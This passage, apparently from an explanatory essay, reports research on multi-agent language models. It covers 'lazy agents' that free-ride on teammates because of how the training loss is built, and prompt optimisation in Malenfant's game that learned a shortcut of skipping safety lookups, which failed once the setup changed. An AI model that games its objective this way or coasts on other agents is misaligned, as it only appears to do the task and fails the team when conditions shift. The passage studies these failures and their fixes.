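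Training can have similar effects without anyone intending them. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) finds that some language models become "lazy agents" when they solve problems together. This resembles free-riding, but the paper traces it to the structure of the training loss, the formula that training minimises. The laziness largely disappeared under a new version of the training, which measures how much each agent influences the result and rewards agents for restarting their reasoning when that helps.

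In Malenfant's game, an automatic method called GEPA rewrote the prompts for Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score, which included the cost of lookups. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the lookup rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts used a shortcut. The unsafe option in that version of the game always had the highest listed value, so an agent could avoid it without looking anything up.

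Skipping the lookup was the right choice for both the agent's score and the team as long as the shortcut worked. But when Malenfant made the position of the unsafe option unpredictable, success fell to 12.5%. The prompts were fixed by then, so the agent kept skipping lookups that would now have helped. Malenfant then tried a different method, which gives credit for a lookup only if it improves the result. With the resulting prompts, Muse looked up the option every time, and the team succeeded whether or not the shortcut worked.
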